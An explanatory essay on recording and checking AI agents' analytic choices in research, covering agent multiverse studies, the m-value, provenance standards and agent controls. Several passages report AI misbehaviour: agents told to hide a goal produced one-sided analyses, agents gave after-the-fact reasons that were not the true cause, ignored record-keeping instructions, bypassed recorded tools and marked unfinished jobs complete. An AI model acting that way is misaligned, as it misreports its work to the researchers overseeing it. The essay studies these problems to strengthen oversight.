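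Reviewing one another's work barely changed the spread in the agents' results. Showing them the five highest-rated reports narrowed it by 80% to 99% among agents whose measures converged, but Gao and Xiao attribute this to copying. After reading the reports, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the agents that switched should have switched to it.

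### When the instructions favour an answer

An experimenter can give agents different motives and keep everything else the same, which is difficult with people. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* with four models and three data sets: the red card data, a trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and a long-running survey of American voters. They fixed the quantity to estimate in advance so that agents couldn't disagree just by answering different questions.

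Each agent received one of five sets of instructions. The neutral set called for a rigorous analysis. A second added that the hypothesis was probably false, and a third added that it was true. The fourth required the agent to search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour of the hypothesis. The fifth made this the agent's main goal, to be achieved by any means, and included an instruction about the purpose of the exercise: "Do not mention this anywhere in your report."

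An AI auditor read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). It rejected runs for faults such as invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or missing uncertainty.

Agents given the fifth set of instructions declared the hypothesis supported much more often than those given the sceptical set, with a gap that ranged from 34 percentage points for the voter survey to 66 for the programming trial. The audit rejected 57% of runs with the fifth set and 21% of those with the sceptical set, which reduced the gap but did not remove it. So some one-sided searches produced analyses that a reviewer with the whole transcript considered sound. A reader with only the report would have had less information, and the report was not supposed to mention the instructions.

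Merely telling an agent that the hypothesis was true or false had a modest effect. This seems to conflict with the findings of Miao and colleagues, whose agents reached opposing conclusions after reading a short statement of belief. Their set-up gave a belief more opportunity to influence the result, because each agent had to fit 100 models and choose one, and was instructed to recall its perspective before every round. The evidence about people is also mixed. Bertran and colleagues cite two studies in which analysts' prior beliefs were only weakly related to their results, but the human teams that Miao and colleagues used for comparison did reach different results depending on their views on immigration.

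Bertran and colleagues also used their agents to test a published description. The agents were given the method that one human team had documented for the red card data and could depart from it where they judged this warranted. Their estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests the choices the team hadn't documented made little difference. But the red card study is famous, and in pilot runs some agents had repeated its published findings without analysing the data. The auditor was meant to catch this, but recall of the findings could still have biased an agent's analysis towards them.

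### The m-value

If researchers can't discover why somebody chose an analysis, they can at least check how unusual its result is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for "multiverse value") for this purpose. It measures how often another acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. This differs from a p-value, which measures how often the same analysis would give a result at least as extreme on new data if there were no effect.

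Let t₀ be the reported result, such as a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error). Let Π be a distribution of acceptable analyses, and T the result of one drawn at random from it. Then

m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

Suppose a team reports a z-score of −4. Among 1,000 acceptable analyses of the same data, 20 give −4 or less and 980 give more. The smaller share is 0.02, and m is twice that, 0.04, to allow for equally unusual results at the other end, as in a two-sided p-value. A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value close to 1. If researchers reported typical draws from Π, their m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% would fall below 0.05.

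Π is hard to find because people rarely record the analyses they try and discard. Miao and colleagues estimate it with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model first writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and of one with no stated belief. Several agents then work from each description, and the software records every analysis they try, including the ones they don't report. AI reviewers check and revise these analyses and discard any with a major error. The m-value comes from comparing a reported result with the results of the other analyses.

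For the question about immigration and welfare, 60 agents produced more than 6,000 analyses at a cost of about $100, of which 4,392 were kept. The middle 95% of their z-scores ran from −5.3, a strongly significant negative effect, to 2.9, a significant positive one. Measured as effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. For this question, the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the limited sample did.

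Miao and colleagues compared this distribution with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. About 121 of the human results (13.5%) had an m-value below 0.05, which places them in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution, when 45 would be expected. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. One team's z-score of −12.2 had an m-value of 0.03, so about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative.

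The researchers consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting, but there are other possible explanations. AI agents had checked the standard errors in the agents' analyses and corrected them where necessary, while the human results were used as reported. A team that underestimated its standard errors would get an inflated z-score and a small m-value even without selective reporting. About 20% of the human analyses also used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. Because each team contributed an average of 21 analyses, a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess.

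The m-value also depends on which agents produce the distribution, though perhaps not heavily. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results.

### Can many analyses replace a reason?

A reader who suspects selective reporting may find the results of many alternative analyses more useful than the analyst's explanation. The results show whether the choice affected the conclusion, and they don't rely on the analyst's honesty or self-knowledge. If every acceptable trimming cutoff gives the same list of genes, the agent's reason for choosing 20 hardly matters for that list.

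However, a small m-value doesn't show why an analyst reached an unusual result. The analyst may have searched for it, made a mistake or used a better method than everyone else. To tell these apart, somebody has to read the justification and may also need the history of the work.

A typical result can also be wrong. The ten Claude plans for the *Bacillus* study all used the genome without *cytK2*, so ten analyses that followed them would have agreed that the toxin gene was silent. In the trimming example, an agent could likewise trim the NovaSeq reads at 20, 25 and 30 without the option for two-colour machines, and the results might agree closely because each analysis left the false Gs in place. The map would then make the gene list look robust. Those analyses don't belong on the map, but only somebody who knows what trimming is for would remove them.

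Which alternative choices are included can determine the verdict on a study. Gao and Xiao had one agent list alternatives for each of the ten management studies and another grade them against fixed criteria. Of 1,857 options, the second agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The software then ran 1,755 of the remaining combinations, at a typical cost of $56 per study. For each study, Gao and Xiao report how often the effect kept its published direction and how often it was also statistically significant.

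The analyses usually matched the published direction but often not its statistical significance. In one study, 95% of the analyses had the published direction, and only 3% were also significant. The low figure depends mainly on how the analyses grouped observations when calculating standard errors. The authors had used small groups, which the grading agent rated invalid. The published result is weak if the agent was right, but if the authors had a good reason for their groups, we can infer little about their work from the 3%. In three of the ten studies, the grading agent rejected a choice behind the paper's own main result.

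Experts don't always agree on such questions either. In the study by Miao and colleagues, agreement between pairs of human reviewers was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of 40 analyses. Using one AI reviewer for every analysis would make the standard more uniform, but the reviewer might share the analysts' blind spots. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses.

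A loose standard for including analyses also causes problems. Balaji and colleagues cite a warning by Del Giudice and Gangestad that a collection of analyses can become a "black hole" if nobody justifies including them. Adding enough bad alternatives can make any finding look fragile. A critic could do this to discredit a sound result, and an author could protect a weak result by leaving out alternatives that undermine it.

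Judges can at least decide before they know which answer each option supports. Gao and Xiao's grading agent works before the software has calculated any of the alternative results. Balaji and colleagues leave the decision to a person, and their software shows that person how much a choice matters but hides the direction in which each option moves the result. This makes it harder to select analyses for their conclusions. Judges still need a reason based on the data and the question to accept or reject each option, because the number of agents that chose it is not a reason.

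## What a checkable account has to contain

To judge a choice on its merits, a reader needs an account that gives the reason for the choice and some way to check it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things a scientist might want to know about a computer system: which algorithm it carries out (functional transparency), how the code carries out that algorithm (structural transparency), and what happened in a particular run, with particular data and hardware (run transparency).

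For Trim Galore, functional transparency is knowing the rule that decides where the program cuts a read. Structural transparency is understanding how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency includes knowing that a particular version processed these reads with a cutoff of 20.

Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. In one of her examples, cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were meant to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the results. In another, cosmic rays corrupt the data in a balloon-borne telescope, an error that nobody could find by reading the code.

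An agent adds a second system, the language model. A laboratory can get all three kinds of transparency for Trim Galore, but not for the model that chose the value of 20. As Creel points out, a person may trace every calculation in a neural network and still not understand why it gave its answer. Better records of what the tools did won't provide that understanding. But one kind of transparency can be enough for a particular goal, so an account can start with the run record and add more where readers need it.

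### The run record

A plan to trim at 20 doesn't prove that anything ran at 20. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2024), in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*, therefore put both the plan and the record of what happened into one standard package, called Workflow Run RO-Crate. It is a folder of files with a description of how they relate, which both people and software can read. The package comes in three levels of detail:

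| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | Programs that somebody ran, with no workflow to coordinate them |
| Workflow Run Crate | One run of a predefined workflow, treated as a single action |
| Provenance Run Crate | Every step within that run, with its settings and intermediate files |

The description links each action to its software, inputs and outputs, and to whoever carried it out. The simplest level probably suits an agent that runs one command after another. If one command's output file is the next command's input, a reader can work out the order of the steps without a workflow file. Galaxy exports descriptions at the middle level.

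Leo and colleagues ran the same image analysis on two workflow systems and got nearly identical descriptions. They then reran both analyses automatically from the packages. Both systems had renamed the input files, but the image format needs a main file and a folder with matching names, so the rerun had to restore the original names. Few people would think to record those names, and the standard now recommends it. Even so, Leo and colleagues write that such packages can support reproducibility but not ensure it.

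Containers help, but they don't record the agent's decisions. Alnasir notes that a container image also doesn't identify the random seed, the model's weights or the hardware, and doesn't guarantee identical numbers from calculations on graphics processors and similar chips.

Readers also need to know that nobody has altered the record. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant whose software keeps the laboratory notebook outside the agent's control. The software can't monitor what happens inside a script that the agent runs, so it compares the working folder before and after. It also stores a hash of each file, which will no longer match if the file changes. A matching hash doesn't show that the result was correct when the software recorded it.

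An accurate record can still mislead a careless reader. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which describes another research workbench, gives several examples. A planned step may never have run, and a review of one version of a table doesn't cover the next version. The workbench also labels files attached to the conversation separately from files the software opened, but neither label proves that a calculation used the file.

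### The decision record

Workflow systems seldom have a place to record why someone chose a setting. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) reports an audit of seven months of a notebook's use by both people and agents. The reason for choosing one curve fit over the alternatives appeared only in the free text of one agent's study.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, propose a structure for recording an agent's decisions. They build on PROV, a web standard that divides the history of data into entities (the data), activities (what happened to the data) and agents (the people or software responsible). To these they add more specific types:

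| Type | What it records | Main links |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | The agent's name and identifier | Responsible for its tool runs and responses |
| Tool execution | One run of a tool, with its inputs and outputs | Informed by one or more model calls |
| Model call | One request to the language model | Uses a prompt and a model, and produces a response |
| Model | Name, provider, temperature and other settings | Used by model calls |

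Ordinary workflow steps go into the same graph. Someone who doubts the trimmed reads could trace them back to the Trim Galore run, then to the model call behind it, and then to the prompt with the quality plot and the old script. They could also follow the links forward to see which later results depended on the trimming. To collect this information, a developer adds a short label to each tool's code and sends model requests through a wrapper that saves them.

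Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a simplified metal 3D printing workflow. For each layer, an agent running on GPT-4o picks a control setting from options that a physics simulation has scored, and each decision feeds into the next. If the agent makes a strange choice at layer 2, an engineer can retrieve the prompt and response and find the later layers that the choice affected. The demonstration is preliminary because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. Souza and colleagues also didn't measure how often such searches find the source of a real error.

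A more basic limit is that the graph doesn't identify what caused a choice. One of the example searches is for the reasoning behind a decision, but it returns the model's response, which may contain a reason that had no effect on the choice. The link to the prompt doesn't identify the cause either, because it covers the whole prompt.

For any workflow in which a model decides what happens next, Alnasir says the record should contain at least the model's version, its input, the decision rule and the branch the workflow took. If the model gives probabilities, a measure of its confidence may belong in the record too. Such a record works well when a model scores chemical compounds and the workflow simulates those above 0.8, because the threshold is an explicit rule. With a language model agent, the only explicit rule is often that the software runs whatever call the model writes.

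A laboratory could make that entry more useful by having the agent write a rule before it sees the data, such as to trim at 20 if the median quality falls below 20 anywhere in the last 15 bases, and otherwise to leave the reads alone. Ordinary code would then apply the rule. The rule would determine each setting, and another laboratory could use it on new reads. Why the model wrote that rule would still be an open question, but there would be only one such question for the whole project instead of one for each folder.

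The record should also include the options the model didn't take, since it can't choose a tool it never saw. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) proposes a compact entry for AI-controlled experiments that holds the goal, the evidence, the candidate actions, their estimated value or uncertainty, the action taken, any human override and the outcome. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recommends noting who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action. In the *Bacillus* reanalysis, such a note would show that the switch from HISAT2 to Kallisto came from a researcher. A reader who saw only the final workflow might credit the choice to the agent's good judgement.

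None of these formats is standard yet. According to *K-Dense BYOK*, a survey of the field found no shared scheme for what an agent's record should contain.

### Evidence for the choice

A justification is much easier to check if it refers to something outside the model. A reader can compare "the median quality falls from 36 to 14 over the last 15 bases" with the quality report, but "a cutoff of 20 is standard practice" gives them little to check.

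Documentation can establish what a setting does if it describes the version that ran and is correct, which readers of the BLAST manual couldn't assume. A measured property of the data can show that the stated reason applies in this case. A comparison run, such as trimming again at 25, shows how much the choice affects the result.

Galaxy lets an agent connect claims to evidence directly. Its notebook pages can display datasets from the analysis history beside the text, so a reader can open the table that a number came from. Baker and colleagues audited the notebook from their *Bacillus* reanalysis and confirmed that every embedded dataset and summary of gene activity came from a real output in the history. This audit rules out invented numbers, but the analysis could still be poor.

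Good evidence for a choice also doesn't prove that the model used that evidence. Testing whether it did takes dozens of runs with an edited prompt, as in the example with Bowtie 2 and STAR, so a laboratory should test only consequential choices. A choice is consequential if a comparison run changes the conclusion, or if the agent will make the same choice again on data that nobody plans to check. The record should include the edited prompts, the counts and the model's exact version, because another version might behave differently.

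### Making an agent keep the record

An agent may fail to keep a record even when its instructions require one. Baker and colleagues told agents to get approval before writing a plan in the project notebook, and the agents followed this instruction in none of 15 runs. The runs used Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, which are well behind current models, so newer agents may follow instructions more reliably, but a laboratory would still have to check that they do.

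Galaxy and Orbit, a desktop program by the same researchers, control an agent in three ways. The weakest is written advice, in files called "skills", on how to choose parameters and organise data. The model can ignore this advice.

Typed tools are stricter. Galaxy-MCP, for example, checks the values in each call to its 45 operations. The Galaxy server also records every tool the agent runs through these calls, and the agent can't edit that record. However, if a call fails, the agent may instead run a script on the researcher's own computer, which Galaxy doesn't record.

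Orbit adds code that intercepts the agent's commands and its attempts to read or change files. Depending on the risk, the code allows the action, prompts the researcher to decide, or blocks it. If the analysis needs a custom script, the agent can register the script as a Galaxy tool with a fixed container and declared inputs, and Galaxy then records it like any other tool. Orbit checks every 15 seconds whether a Galaxy job has finished, without going through the model.

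These controls were incomplete in version 0.8.0. Orbit wrote each job's status into a notebook that the model could edit. If the agent marked a step as complete while the job was still running, Orbit logged the problem but did not block the entry. The next development version refuses such entries by default. In 12 scripted sessions, each run three times, its developers found that every refusal was correct and that it accepted accurate entries.

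The researchers write that this guarantee applies to "the record rather than the science". Galaxy recorded the unsuitable HISAT2 run as accurately as the Kallisto run that replaced it.

Galaxy also doesn't store which language model submitted a job. Only Orbit's local logs contain this information. During the malaria protein analysis, the researchers switched among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, so someone who opens the public history can see every setting but not which model chose it.

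### Letting rules choose the tools

A laboratory could avoid much of this trouble by not letting a language model pick the tools. *APE* (Kasalica and Lamprecht, 2020) presents the Automated Pipeline Explorer, which builds workflows from explicit rules. Experts first describe what each tool does and the types and formats of its inputs and outputs. For biology, the terms come from *EDAM*, a shared vocabulary of operations, data types, identifiers, topics and formats.

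The user then states the available data, the result they want and any other conditions, but doesn't have to name any software. In one example, the user has measurements of protein fragments from a mass spectrometer and wants an index of how strongly the fragments repel water. The workflow must identify the fragments, validate the identifications and predict how long each fragment takes to pass through a separating column.

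APE translates all this into a logical formula, and a standard program called a SAT solver searches for ways to make the formula true. Each solution is a workflow that meets the user's conditions. For instance, Comet identifies the fragments and writes the results in the pepXML format. PeptideProphet, which assesses such identifications statistically, can read pepXML, so the solver can put it after Comet.

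The solver's derivation also explains its choice of tools. Comet is in the workflow because its description satisfies the stated conditions, and a reader can check each condition. If somebody removes pepXML from the description of PeptideProphet, the solver can no longer connect the two programs directly. Nobody needs 60 runs to find out whether the stated reason was the real one. This is functional transparency in Creel's sense, which a language model's choice of tool lacks.

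However, the explanation covers only what the rules cover. Many workflows usually satisfy the same conditions, and the rules don't rank them. For example, a solver that uses only data types has no basis for choosing DESeq2 over edgeR, and APE couldn't derive a quality cutoff of 20 from its descriptions of operations and formats. Experts would have to write further rules for such choices, covering sample sizes, sequencing machines and the purpose of the study.

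Writing these descriptions takes a lot of work. *Automated workflow composition in mass spectrometry-based proteomics* finds that all such systems need rich and consistent descriptions of tools, which usually don't exist. *Loose programming of GIS workflows with geo‐analytical concepts* reports that geographers had no ready-made vocabulary for the task, and that making a sensible map involves far more than matching data types. The solver also can't use a new program until somebody describes it, and a wrong description leads it to make a bad choice and explain that choice faithfully. Kasalica and Lamprecht recommend that a small group of experts maintain the descriptions for everybody else.

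A language model could turn the researcher's request into a list of conditions, and the solver could find the workflows that meet them. The model might still misunderstand the request, but the researcher would only have to check a short list of conditions. The laboratory would still need a decision record for choices that the rules can't settle.

### A completed record for the number 20

The table below fills in such a record for the agent that trimmed reads at 20. All the details are invented. The reads come from a four-colour machine, and the folder contains an old script that also uses 20.

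| Entry | Content | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Trim Galore 0.6.10, quality cutoff 20 set in the call, two-colour option off | Trimming reports and container hash |
| Data | 12 files of reads in, 12 trimmed files out | Hash of each file |
| Failed or abandoned attempts | One call failed because the output folder was missing; no other cutoff tried | Log of all calls |
| Who decided | The model chose the tool and cutoff; the researcher approved a plan that gave neither | Session log |
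| Model | Model M, version of 1 October 2026, temperature 1 | Session log |
| Input to the model | The request, the quality report, the tool descriptions and the old script | Saved prompt |
| Options | Trim Galore and fastp | Tool list in the saved prompt |
| Decision rule | None; the software ran the call as written | The agent's code |
| Stated reason | "The quality plot showed a drop towards the ends", written after the call | Session log |
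| Evidence from the data | Median quality falls from 36 to 14 over the last 15 bases | Quality report |
| Documentation | The cutoff removes low-quality bases from the ends of reads | Trim Galore's manual |
| Comparison | 412 genes at a cutoff of 20, of which 405 also appear at 25, at 30 and without trimming | Saved runs |
| Test of the stated reason | The agent chose 20 in 19 of 20 repeats, in 18 of 20 with reads of even quality, and in 4 of 20 when the old script said 25 | Edited prompts and counts |
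| Conclusion | 20 suits these reads, but the agent mostly copied it from the script | The entries above |
| Before reuse | Check the type of machine and the quality of the new reads | – |

The agent chose an acceptable cutoff but explained its choice incorrectly. Changing the script lowered the share of sessions with a cutoff of 20 by 75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Changing the reads lowered it by only 5 points, with a margin of about 16, so the quality plot might have had a modest effect but was not the main cause. The laboratory can keep its list of genes, but it shouldn't let this agent trim the next folder unsupervised, especially if the folder contains another old script.

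The entries depend on one another. Without the saved prompt, nobody would have known that there was a script to test. If the laboratory had skipped the test, the quality report would have made the agent's explanation look well supported. A colleague who just wants to rerun the analysis needs only the first two rows of the table.

### What journals ask for

Journals generally ask for much less. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI in publishing to its recommendations in January 2026. Oxford University Press updated its guidelines for authors and editors in September, after a survey found that 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use (*Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 2026). The publisher PLOS has also revised its policies on AI use and disclosure (*Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use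 of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Readers learn very little about an analysis from a disclosure that a model helped with it. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, advises authors to name specific AI tools in the methods section and to treat them as rigorously as any other research instrument. PJOHNS, a small Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, has a stricter rule. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires authors who use AI for analysis or code to describe this in both the abstract and the methods, and also asks for the full prompt, the date and time, and the tool's version.

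That rule suits a chatbot that answers a single question. An agent may call its model hundreds of times, and each prompt can include files and the output of earlier steps. An author could reasonably take "the full prompt" to mean only the request the researcher typed, which in the trimming example would leave out the old script.

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) similarly criticizes journals in general for asking whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner wants researchers to keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. Trattner is mainly concerned with systems that help decide what to study, but the argument applies equally to the choice of tools and settings. Keeping the record during the work also makes it harder to invent reasons once the results are known.

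Clinical laboratories have a further incentive. *A Checklist for Reproducible Computational Analysis in Clinical Metabolomics Research* (Du, Aristizabal-Henao and colleagues, 2022) notes that a new diagnostic test or treatment must be reproducible to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Burden, privacy and closed models

Researchers may not fill in long records. Experts in metabolomics, the study of small molecules in the body, published minimum reporting standards in 2007. More than a decade later, several studies found that researchers followed the standards poorly, partly because the amount of information to report was overwhelming. Du and colleagues responded with a checklist of eight items.

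The record for the number 20 has 15 entries. At that length, a record of all the decisions in one of the red card analyses, which contained about 18 each, would run to about 270 entries. *Beyond FAIR Data* argues that people should have to explain only consequential choices. But consequential choices don't always look important beforehand. Few people would have expected the number of samples in Hokken and colleagues' statistical model to matter.

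Software can fill in everything in the table down to the stated reason without asking the model or the researcher. Comparison runs can then show which few choices affect the result, so people can focus on justifying those.

A complete record may contain information a laboratory can't publish, such as patients' details or passwords the agent came across. Orbit blocks access to known password files and removes from its logs the access keys it holds. Alnasir warns that files produced midway through an analysis can also contain sensitive information, and that rules written only for raw data and final results may miss them.

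Withholding part of a record is better than withholding all of it, as long as readers can see what is missing. *AIPOCH Open-Science* lets researchers leave out a file but keep its identity and its place in the history, and marks the content as unavailable. It refuses some omissions because the same content also appears in evidence that has to stay. A reader of the record of omissions would know that the agent had seen a script, even if the script was confidential. A reviewer with permission to see the script could check it against the published hash.

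A laboratory that uses a closed model can save the model's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself. *AIPOCH Open-Science* cites a distinction between models that leave behind a lasting product, such as a script, and models that a published calculation still has to call. After the company withdraws the model, other scientists can rerun the analysis if the model only wrote the script, but not if the workflow calls the model to choose a cutoff for every new folder.

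In both cases, testing a stated reason requires access to the model. Once the company retires that version, nobody can repeat the session with a different script in the folder, and a test on its successor may give a different answer. A laboratory that relies on a closed model should therefore test the model's most important choices before publishing, while the version that made them is still available.
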